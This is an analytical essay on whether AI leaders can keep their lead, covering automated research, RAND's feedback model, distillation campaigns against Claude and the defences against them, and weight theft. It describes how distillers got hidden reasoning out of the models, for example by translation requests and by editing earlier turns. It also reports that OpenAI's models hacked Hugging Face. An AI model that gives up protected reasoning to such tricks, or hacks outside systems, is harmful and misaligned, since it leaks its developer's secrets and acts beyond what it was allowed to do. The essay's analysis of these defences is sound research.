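Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits eight kinds of curve to data on AI progress, including a straight line, a line that can change slope once, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. Fitting the line with one change of slope separately to leaders and followers would show whether they speed up on the same date or at the same score. But if followers lag by only four months, they may release just one or two models between the date when leaders speed up and the date when followers reach the same score, which would make the two cases hard to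 tell apart.

A large change in pace would be easier to detect. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has doubled in speed within a year. A follower that was six months behind should stay six months behind if its pace doubled only when it reached the capability level at which Anthropic's had doubled. If both companies' pace doubled at the same time, the lag should fall to about three months.

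Catch-up time is hard to measure because leaders rarely stop improving their models. Researchers can record how long followers took to match a particular model, as SemiAnalysis did, but the leaders usually released better models in the meantime, and the followers could learn from those too. The recorded times may therefore underestimate how long a follower would need if the leader stopped.

Kokotajlo suggested testing whether a lead's power depends on its length in years or on the number of new ideas it contains, by checking whether the years of lead needed for a decisive advantage have fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year. This would require a way to count ideas across centuries and enough wars between states with known technological gaps. Supplies, allies and disease also helped decide many of those wars, so a relationship might show up in the data only if it were very strong.

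## Whether automated research helps the leader more than its followers

Automation lengthens a lead in months only if it speeds up the leader more than the follower, or if it comes when the follower slows down. Whether either happens depends on who can use the best automated researcher and how many chips they have to run it.

### How AI speeds up work on its successor

Developers improve AI by using more computing power and by improving the software, which here means everything apart from the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. AI has gradually taken on more of the software work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff at first wrote all their code themselves, then used chatbots for short snippets from 2023, and from 2025 had coding agents that could write and edit whole files.

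Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI did all of this work. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained an automated researcher can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this would rise to many millions within a few years.

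They also estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, meaning that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved in that time. This figure is a compromise between about eight months for training models and about four for running them. They suggest, as a rough guess, that millions of automated researchers might shorten the doubling time to "a month or two", which would make progress three to six times as fast.

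Whether progress would keep accelerating depends, as in Bostrom's formula, on whether research effort grows faster than improvements get harder to find. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of total research effort produced more than one doubling of efficiency. In past image recognition research, each doubling of effort produced about 1.4 doublings of efficiency, but the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate for computer chess was 0.8.

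These estimates cover the speed of progress, not who would be ahead. If all developers sped up on the same day, leads measured in months would shrink, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars in a strong wind. However, Eth and Davidson mention that the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what a human expert does in one second, which would favour whoever has the most chips. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and a developer with a tenth of the chips would get the equivalent of a few hundred.

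### A follower that uses the leader's model

Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, questions whether automated research would protect a lead. If a leader's sixth model builds its seventh, and the seventh builds the eighth, a follower could then use the eighth to build its own ninth. If the research for each generation costs $10 billion, the leader would have spent $20 billion on the seventh and eighth models, and the follower nothing. The follower might even finish its ninth model before the leader does. Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how the leader could prevent this, legally or technically.

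The usual reply is that the leader needn't sell its eighth model. It could use the model for its own research and sell a weaker or more specialised one, or sell only the products the model helps to make. It could also sell limited access. A follower that rents the model runs it on the leader's chips, so the leader decides how many automated researchers the follower gets. This reply fails if someone steals the weights. The leader also gives up income if it keeps its best model off the market.

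Leaders may already use their best models before anyone else can. Willison (2026), an AI blogger, discusses a chart of how much OpenAI's researchers spend on AI. The median researcher's daily spending rose from about $150 in early July 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the staff had got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it some weeks before the public did. But spending could also have risen because the new model cost more to run.

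Whitfill's opponents need much more than a few weeks' head start if they expect a permanent lead. If the leader always releases its models three months late, the follower's automated researchers stay three months behind but improve as fast as the leader's. Whitfill's objection is therefore stronger against a leader that delays its releases than against one that stops releasing its best models.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

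Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, offers the most explicit model of how a lead could feed itself. It has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- x, the technology gap, is how much better the leader's technology is.
- z, the deployment gap, is how much more the leader uses AI in its economy.
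- h, the hardware gap, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.

All three are logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the two are equal, and a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower. Leaving aside the temporary head start that sets the model going, the gaps change as follows:

rate of change of x = λx·x + β·z

rate of change of z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

rate of change of h = μ·y + λh·h

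The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years, because the follower learns and imitates. If λx is positive, better technology helps the leader improve its technology further, and the gap widens. The other terms link the gaps to one another. Using AI teaches the leader how to improve it (β), and better AI gets used more widely (ρ). The τ term holds deployment back, but only when deployment runs ahead of hardware. In that case, the leader also learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run, so h replaces z in the equation for technology. The variable y is the gap in income per person, and μ is how strongly higher income raises investment in hardware.

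When hardware is plentiful and investors respond quickly, the gaps close only if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

If λx and λz are both −0.2, each gap would close on its own, and the product of the two values is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the gaps still close. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above 0.04, so the gaps grow. The leader's wider use of AI then improves its technology faster than the follower can imitate it, which Sytsma calls a flywheel.

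Scarce hardware slows the flywheel but can create another kind of feedback, because a richer leader can buy more hardware. The second condition then becomes λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ. With λx and λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.02, so the condition fails and the gaps grow if β is above 0.2.

A lead can therefore grow in this model even if AI doesn't speed up AI research. If λx is positive, the lead always grows, because λx·λz can't exceed β·ρ. λz is always negative, so the product is negative, while β·ρ is never below zero. Most of the results therefore depend on how likely λx is to be positive and how large it can be.

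### How much of the speed-up followers share

To find the highest plausible value of λx, Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates and multiplies four numbers:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year

The 1.4 is the current pace of software progress, a doubling every six months expressed as a continuous growth rate. The 4 is how many times as fast research would go if automated, a value within Eth and Davidson's range of three to six. Subtracting 1 leaves only the extra speed. The 0.5 is the share of software progress that matters for a country's technology as a whole. The 0.25 is the share of the extra speed that still separates the two countries after the follower has imitated what it can.

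This last share is what the dispute is about. If Whitfill is right and followers can soon use the leader's latest model, it should be close to 0. If the leader keeps its models to itself and nothing leaks, it should be close to 1. Sytsma sets it at a quarter "for simplicity". He does point to evidence that better algorithms account for 40 to 60% of recent progress in AI, but that supports the 0.5 and has no bearing on the 0.25. The result changes in proportion to the assumed share:

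| Share of the extra speed that followers don't get | Upper value of λx |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 (Sytsma) | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2.1 |

By comparison, going from the bottom to the top of Eth and Davidson's range moves the result only from 0.35 to 0.88.

The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. Followers have recently trailed by a few months. If a follower automated four months after the leader and sped up just as much, the technology gap would grow by only 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 × 4/12 = 0.7, even if the follower learned nothing from the leader in those four months. The leader's advantage would double and then stop growing. In Sytsma's simulations, λx stays the same for twenty years.

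The calculation also doesn't match the equation that uses its result. The calculation gives the amount that the gap x gains each year, but the equation multiplies λx by x, so the gap grows faster as it gets larger. If x starts at 0.5, the leader's technology is 65% better than the follower's. Adding 0.5 a year brings x to 3 after five years, which makes the leader 20 times better. If x instead grows at a yearly rate of 0.5 times its current size, as in the equation, it reaches about 6.1, which makes the leader about 440 times better. The equation gives slower growth than the calculation while the gap is below 1, but over twenty years it can give much more growth.

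### What the simulations found

Sytsma rounds 0.53 down to 0.5 and lets λx take any value from −0.30 to 0.50 with equal probability. He treats his other uncertain numbers the same way, using the full range from 0 to 1 for β and ρ, which have no historical precedent. He then runs 4,000 twenty-year simulations, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Half assume that investment responds quickly to differences in productivity, and half that it responds slowly.

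He counted how often the conditions for closing the gaps held, and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To get that far ahead in twenty years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | 100-fold income gap, fast investment | 100-fold income gap, slow investment |
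|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly affected how often the gap closed. In the remaining runs, the gap was on course to grow but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

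The table's 50% figure depends on the range Sytsma assumed for λx, so it is not an estimate of the chance of economic domination. That range extends further above zero than below it, so λx is positive in 62.5% of draws, and in all of those the lead must grow. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. About 78% of runs with a positive λx reached that gap, compared with only about 5% of runs with a negative λx, and nearly all of that 5% did so because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. If Sytsma had assumed that followers share nearly all of the leader's extra speed, most of the extreme outcomes would have disappeared.

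He also tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap once the leader was five times as rich. In the stronger of two policies, the follower restricts the leader's access to computing power and slows the leader's investment in hardware. At full strength, this policy prevented the gap in 93% of the cases where λx was negative, but in only 12% of those where it was positive. The weaker policy, which limited where the leader's AI could spread, prevented it in 19% and 1% of those cases, respectively. Acting earlier helped, and the stronger policy then worked in about a quarter of the cases where λx was positive.

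Sytsma concludes that a lead based on self-improving AI is hard to stop. But even at full strength, the stronger policy lowers λx by just 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.5. A policy that did more to spread the leader's methods, and so lowered λx by 0.3, might have had very different results. The 93% figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

He also acknowledges that the model assumes AI can replace human workers completely, that its owners keep control of it, and that the strength of each feedback never changes. He notes that imitation might speed up as the gap widens, since there is more to gain from it, and that the gap could then level off at some very large size instead of growing forever. He doesn't claim to forecast anything. His model is most useful for showing that a lead could grow through income and hardware alone, and how much the outcome depends on what followers can copy.

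### How far automation has gone

The other approach is to look for signs that leads have already begun to grow. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026 using a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, people do the work without AI, and at level 5, AI does it without people. At level 4, where Anthropic says AI "leads" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or above, but none was at level 5.

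The share of work that AI leads can rise much faster than the pace of research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two statements are consistent, because things other than AI's contribution may also have improved during that year.

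The time needed to review code may be part of the reason. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, though the real gain in productivity was unclear. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review had become the constraint. If a job used to need eight hours of writing and eight of review, and AI made the writing eight times faster, the job would still take nine hours, making it only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

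AI may also be doing the easiest research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. This would limit the leader's advantage, because people might have found many of the same improvements soon anyway, and a follower with slightly weaker AI could find most of what the leader's AI finds.

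### Whether the feedback is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further algorithmic improvements. Past discoveries can also make new ones easier or harder to find. The paper expresses each of these effects as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%.

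Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. Past discoveries alone then make the next improvements 0.5% larger. AI also becomes 0.5% more capable, and every 1% of capability makes the improvements 0.8% larger, which adds another 0.4%. The total of 0.9% is less than the original 1%, so growth gradually slows unless the company adds people or chips. If every 1% of capability made the improvements 1.2% larger instead, the total would be 1.1%, and growth would accelerate without more people or chips.

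Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. In a METR note (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

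The 15% threshold is for AI progress as a whole, so we can't use it to predict when a lead would start to grow. Research could accelerate past the threshold at every company at once, or a leader could pull away while the feedback was still below it. But the 9% gives a rough idea of how much early access to a model helps. If the leader gains 14 points a year, as in the earlier worked example, a model it keeps to itself for three months is 3.5 points better than anything the follower can use. At 9% a point, compounded, its researchers would be about 35% more productive, and at 15%, about 63%.

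That is a substantial advantage, but a leader could have it in AI research and in little else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving AI on research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. A leader whose AI got better mainly at optimising algorithms might gain much less economic or military power than one would expect from its research progress.

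### Computing power as a bottleneck

Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up research by the same amount if they have to wait for chips. AI companies need computing power to run automated researchers, test their ideas and train the resulting models. Cunningham and colleagues list each of these as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour and data. Eth and Davidson also take the problem seriously, but point out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past. Automated researchers could therefore get more experiments out of the same chips.

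A shortage of chips can help the leader or limit it. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount of research a company does equals √(researchers × experiments). Two companies have the same number of human researchers, but the leader has ten times as many chips and runs ten times as many experiments, so it does √10, or about 3.2, times as much research. Once both automate their research, the leader can also run ten times as many AI researchers, so it does √(10 × 10), or ten, times as much, even if both companies use the same model. Whitfill's follower could therefore copy everything the leader has except its chips and still fall further behind.

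The result is different if researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all. If both companies already have more ideas than they can test, extra researchers add nothing. The leader would do ten times as much research as the follower both before and after automation, and having the better model would hardly matter. Real research is probably somewhere between these cases. METR's two economists say the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming, so it is hard to say how far automation would turn the leader's advantage in chips into faster research.

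Either way, access to the leader's model wouldn't be enough for a follower with few chips to catch up. This strengthens the case for lasting leads where the difference in computing power is large, as it is between American and Chinese developers. Whitfill's objection is stronger for American companies with similar numbers of chips.

### Why 2026 is a poor test

The lags measured so far don't clearly show that automation has widened leads, but they are a weak test, partly because several other things changed at the same time. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If leaders improved faster in 2026, some of the gain may have come from added computing power rather than automation. Leaders also slowed their own progress. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives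 over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such pauses could shorten a lead that automation would otherwise have lengthened.

Comparing the leading American companies with one another wouldn't help much either. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that all of them have begun to automate large parts of their research. If they began at about the same time, none should have gained much on the others. Comparing them with followers that have weaker models would be more useful, but Anthropic's index covers only Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If followers published the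 same figures, researchers could check whether leaders gain more from automating research.

An effect is also harder to see because Claude's share of the work rose mostly between February and August 2026, and the resulting models will take months to train and release.

Even a large effect would be slow to appear in the measured lag. Suppose that automation makes the leader's research 1.5 times as fast, while a follower four months behind doesn't speed up. For the first four months, the follower is still retracing what the leader did before it automated, so the lag stays at four months. After six months the lag is only about 4.7 months, and that increase is much smaller than the differences between one test and another. After a year it would be about 6.7 months, if the follower had still not automated its own research. The capability gap shows the effect sooner. If both had been gaining 14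 points a year before the leader automated, the gap would grow from 4.7 points to 8.2 in the first six months.

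## Whether a leader could keep its models and methods secret

A leader benefits most from an automated researcher if followers can't use it or find out how to build one. Followers could read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers, download its released weights or steal its unreleased ones. They could also learn only that something works and then figure out how to do it. The leader can close some of these routes by choice, but closing the others depends on its security.

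### Papers, released weights and staff

A published paper can describe a new method in enough detail for followers to try it, and give them results to compare with their own. Released weights give them a finished model for free. The leader can stop publishing papers and releasing weights at any time, but it can't take back what is already out. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, and Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to do the same. If so, followers will also learn less from one another.

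Advanced AI would probably make it easier for a leader to stop publishing. Human researchers want to publish because papers help them get their next job, an incentive that AI systems doing research wouldn't have. Releasing weights would also help competitors more than it does now, because anyone who downloaded a model that could do AI research could run copies of it as researchers.

Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. A company can't stop them from leaving, but automation would let it share its secrets with fewer people. If each person who knows the secrets has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, a company with 1,000 such people can expect ten leaks a year, but with only 50 it can expect one every two years. If its research also ran ten times as fast, it would make as much progress between leaks as it used to make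 in 20 years.

But each of those 50 people could probably reveal more than a researcher can today. An engineer at a large AI company may know one part of the training process well, but someone who supervises an automated laboratory could ask the AI to explain all of it. Rivals would also have only 50 people to bribe or threaten, so they could spend more on each.

### Knowing that it can be done

Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to build a new kind of model, only one works, and a follower needs a month to test each. The follower will take ten and a half months on average to find the right one. If the leader's product shows that the answer must be one of four, the average falls to two and a half months. The follower also knows that one of them works, so it is less likely to give up.

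A leader can keep rivals from learning what its AI can do only by hiding the achievement itself. Rivals may learn a lot even from a model that few people can use. After Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had a Gatling gun. He had learned how far AI hacking had come without having to use the model.

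A leader that used its best AI only for its own research could keep its achievements secret, but automation would also make that secrecy less useful. A follower with enough automated researchers and chips could test all 20 candidate methods at once, so it would gain little from knowing what the leader had achieved.

### What developers allege about distillation

Distillation is the best test of whether a leader can close off a way for rivals to catch up, because developers have tried hard to prevent it and have published some of the results. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. When Anthropic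 released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days it covers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
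|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals don't show how much the followers' models learned. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it had already taken. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models', and saved at least some for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

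Distillers most want Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering. If a student model is trained only on the answers to hard problems, its training data leaves out how the teacher model reached them. Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the transcripts to train three generations of its Qwen models.

Alibaba also used Claude to study new model designs and to build training environments for its own models. Whitfill predicted that a follower would use the leader's model to do its research. Alibaba's use is a modest version of that, and hiding Claude's reasoning wouldn't prevent it.

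Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of original changes to its architecture. This may be true even if Anthropic's allegations are also true, since a company can invent a better architecture and then train the model on the answers of another company's model. Moonshot said this two months before Anthropic published its claim about forwarded requests, so it was not responding to that claim.

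The allegations rest on Anthropic's own records, such as account details and payment methods, and outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also wants stricter export controls and argues that distillation makes the current controls look less effective than they are. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people linked to Moonshot, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the problem but doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

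### The defences of 2026

Anthropic first tried to hide Claude's reasoning by showing users only a summary. Distillers then found ways to make Claude reveal the full version later, such as asking it to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. One developer sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the developer then used the few tricks that worked in a larger campaign.

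Anthropic then tightened its defences. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, accounts opened since 31 August that connect their own software to Anthropic's newest models cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the models' reasoning. Anthropic also stopped older, less protected models from reading newer models' reasoning. Two filters screen for attempts to extract reasoning, and since late September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

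Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that these measures had cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. This refers to the amount of reasoning extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also says its filters wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. The company measured these figures itself, on its own service, so they leave out whatever distillers now take from other companies.

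The five campaigns in the table add up to about 190 million exchanges. A 90% cut would leave about 19 million, more than the 16 million that alarmed Anthropic in February, while a 99% cut would leave about 2 million. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so distillers might still gain a lot after a 90% cut, but much less after a 99% cut.

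OpenAI reports a bigger improvement. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request. On average, they succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, recovering a million pieces of reasoning would take about 1.9 million attempts against the first model and 500 million against the second. But the average may understate what a patient distiller could get by finding the trick that works best and using only that one, as the developer with 12,000 tricks did.

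Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, and gave up. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. SenseTime instead bought transcripts from intermediaries that had saved their customers' conversations with Claude. To stop distillers from switching models, all the companies with strong models and the cloud services that resell access would have to defend the models about equally well. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic accepts it needs their cooperation and says it has turned away significant revenue by blocking distillers.

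### What happened to the Chinese developers

The best evidence that safeguards against distillation have slowed followers comes from unnamed sources. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in late November 2026, says Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but hadn't. One source blamed the delay partly on the safeguards. The report says the safeguards slowed Moonshot too.

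Tom's Hardware attributes the GLM-5.5 delay to a shortage of chips, but the American rule that restricts renting chips abroad took effect only on 19 November. The rule can't have done much to delay a model that was due the same month, though it may well delay GLM-5.5 further. Another possible cause is the size of GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November and claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about the size of GLM-5.5. If that's right, Z.ai can still improve its models while GLM-5.5 is delayed.

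Tom's Hardware's forecast of a nine-month lag appears to have come from inside DeepSeek. SBS News' *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체* summarises, in Korean, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. According to one source, people at DeepSeek estimated that they were three to six months behind the best American models and would be nine months behind if American companies blocked distillation completely. On these estimates, distillation shortens DeepSeek's lag by three to six months. The Institute for Progress had estimated a reduction of about six and a half months for Chinese developers in general.

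Both estimates are guesses, but they suggest that preventing distillation would lengthen the lead without making it last. Without distillation, a follower nine months behind could keep following for years if its own research kept pace.

Chinese developers are also looking for ways around the defences. Employees told The Information that it is becoming almost impossible to extract the full reasoning of the best American models. Their companies therefore give the same question to an American model and to their own, ask the American model to criticise their model's answer, and repeat. This method needs only the American model's visible answers. American companies could make those answers worse too, and Chinese developers say some models already give shallower answers to suspicious questions. But a company can't do this to all its customers without ruining its product.

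Better AI could help a leader recognise a distillation campaign spread over thousands of accounts, but it could also help rivals write millions of requests that look like ordinary customers' work. A leader that sells its best model to the public will probably never stop distillation completely.

### Withholding the best model

A leader can also refuse to sell its best model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the public. Withholding them may have worked better than any filter, although spies might still reach them through a partner with access.

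Anthropic released Fable 5, the public counterpart to Mythos, in June, about two months after it gave the first partners Mythos Preview. But it added safeguards that make Fable's hacking skills harder to use or copy, so it is still withholding some of what Mythos can do.

Followers made progress in hacking anyway. According to The Tribune, an American government centre judged GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (Z.ai), to be the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks and able to build complete attacks. Anthropic says Zhipu got some of this skill by distilling another American company's best model. The centre compared GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models, so its judgement doesn't show that Zhipu had matched Mythos Preview. Still, the case shows that one company's restraint does little to protect a capability while competitors sell models with similar skills.

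Selling a model but blocking its most dangerous uses offers less protection than withholding it. OpenAI's safeguards block help with cyberattacks, but its models still help customers write software and find flaws in it. OpenAI warns that a student model trained on many such harmless answers may learn skills that also help with attacks. In experiments, Anthropic found that distilling a leading model can help the student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the exchanges contain little about either subject.

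If AI did most of the research, the sales a leader lost by withholding a model would matter less, because the leader could still use the model to do research.

### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model would give a follower far more than distilling it would. The thief gets the model itself, including any abilities its owner withheld, and can read all its reasoning, train it further and remove its safeguards. If the model can do AI research, the thief also gets a copy of the leader's research workforce, which isn't possible when the researchers are human.

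Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risk of theft makes a huge lead unlikely. They refer to RAND's five-level scale for the security of model weights. A company at level 5 can withstand even a powerful state's top-priority operations. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that none could reach level 4 or 5 with quick fixes over a few months. When Anthropic strengthened security for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it aimed to protect the weights from non-state attackers.

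A company might therefore have to start improving its security long before it had an AI that a state would try its hardest to steal. If research then sped up so much that a few months made the difference between an ordinary lead and a decisive one, a company that had waited wouldn't have time to catch up on security.

A thief must also know how to use the stolen model. Weights don't show how their owner trained the model, so a thief might be able to run it without knowing how to build the next one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI could supply some of the missing expertise. A stolen automated researcher would be especially helpful because it could study its own weights and suggest improvements.

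### Whether a thief could run what it stole

Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much AI computing power as China. If each country used the same share of its computing power to run the same automated researcher, China could run about 90,000 copies when the United States ran a million. That would still be a very large research staff, though the copies would have to share chips with their experiments.

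Chinese chips are better suited to running a stolen model than their raw speed suggests. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, but it has only twice the memory and can read from memory about five times as fast. A model has to fit in memory, and how fast it produces text often depends on how quickly the chip can read the weights. So a thief might need two to 25 Huawei chips to replace one of Nvidia's, depending on the task. Training a new model would usually take a number nearer the top of that range.

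A single theft closes the capability gap only temporarily if the thief then improves more slowly than the leader. Suppose the leader gains 56 points a year on a capability index, and the thief, which has fewer chips, gains 28. They are level right after the theft, but six months later the thief is 14 points behind. To keep up, it would have to steal again, perhaps from a company that had noticed the first theft and improved its security. A thief that could copy every new model would never fall far behind, however few chips it had for training.

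A single theft just before the leader was ready to use its advantage could still decide the outcome. If the thief only had to defend itself during the months when the leader could use that advantage, it wouldn't need to keep up for years.

### AI that guards and AI that breaks in

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI might let companies reliably prevent theft, since a large project could use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software. If a rival state gets the same hacking ability four months after the leader, it will find only the flaws that the leader failed to fix in those four months.

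This head start helps with only part of the problem. AI can find software flaws faster than a company can replace faulty hardware, and finding them doesn't protect against an employee who has taken a bribe. Chips and other equipment come from suppliers that may have weaker security than the company itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it is not yet known whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. They add that the answer matters most between great powers, because neither can count on having far more resources than the other.

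An automated laboratory also creates a new kind of insider, because AI that designs and trains its successors needs access to the code and experimental results, and possibly to the weights. Distillers have already tricked Claude into revealing reasoning that Anthropic wanted to hide, and a spy who could send messages to the AIs doing this work might try something similar. The laboratory could keep these AIs off outside networks, but they would then have to do without new public research or wait for someone to check it and bring it in.

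A determined leader could probably make distillation, publications and staff moves much less useful to its followers. The argument that it could also keep its weights safe from a powerful state is much weaker, because it depends on companies reaching a level of security they lacked in 2025 and on AI helping defenders more than attackers.

### Evidence that would help

OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on a stronger model's visible answers and tested how much more hacking skill the student gained if it also saw the stronger model's exact reasoning. Researchers could repeat this experiment for general ability and vary the amount of data. If a student learned nearly as much from 1% of the reasoning as from all of it, cutting the amount that followers collect by 99% would do little to slow them. Outside auditors would also have to confirm how far collection had fallen, and check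 several companies at once to see whether distillers had switched to another company's models.

Theft is harder to study because a company may not notice it, and neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it, so the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. A better test would be to hire skilled outside teams to try to steal the weights, with as much time and money as a state might spend, and publish the highest RAND level at which each company stopped them. Companies would need to repeat the test as AI got better at hacking.

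The new chip rule will also delay the next Chinese models, so the effect of the distillation defences would be easier to see in a follower outside China that had relied on distillation. If that follower fell several months further behind with the same chips and staff, the most likely cause would be that it had lost access to the leading models' reasoning.

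## Whether a leader could hold its rivals back

A follower that has lost access to the leader's models can still do its own research if it has enough chips, money and staff, so a leader might try to take some of these away. It could ask its government for export controls, outbid rivals for scarce equipment or lobby for rules that small companies can't afford to follow, all without advanced AI. It would need advanced AI to disable another state's AI projects, or to build weapons that could frighten that state into abandoning them. There is some evidence about how well export controls work, because the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, but nobody has yet used superior AI to stop a rival state's research.

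### The rule on rented chips

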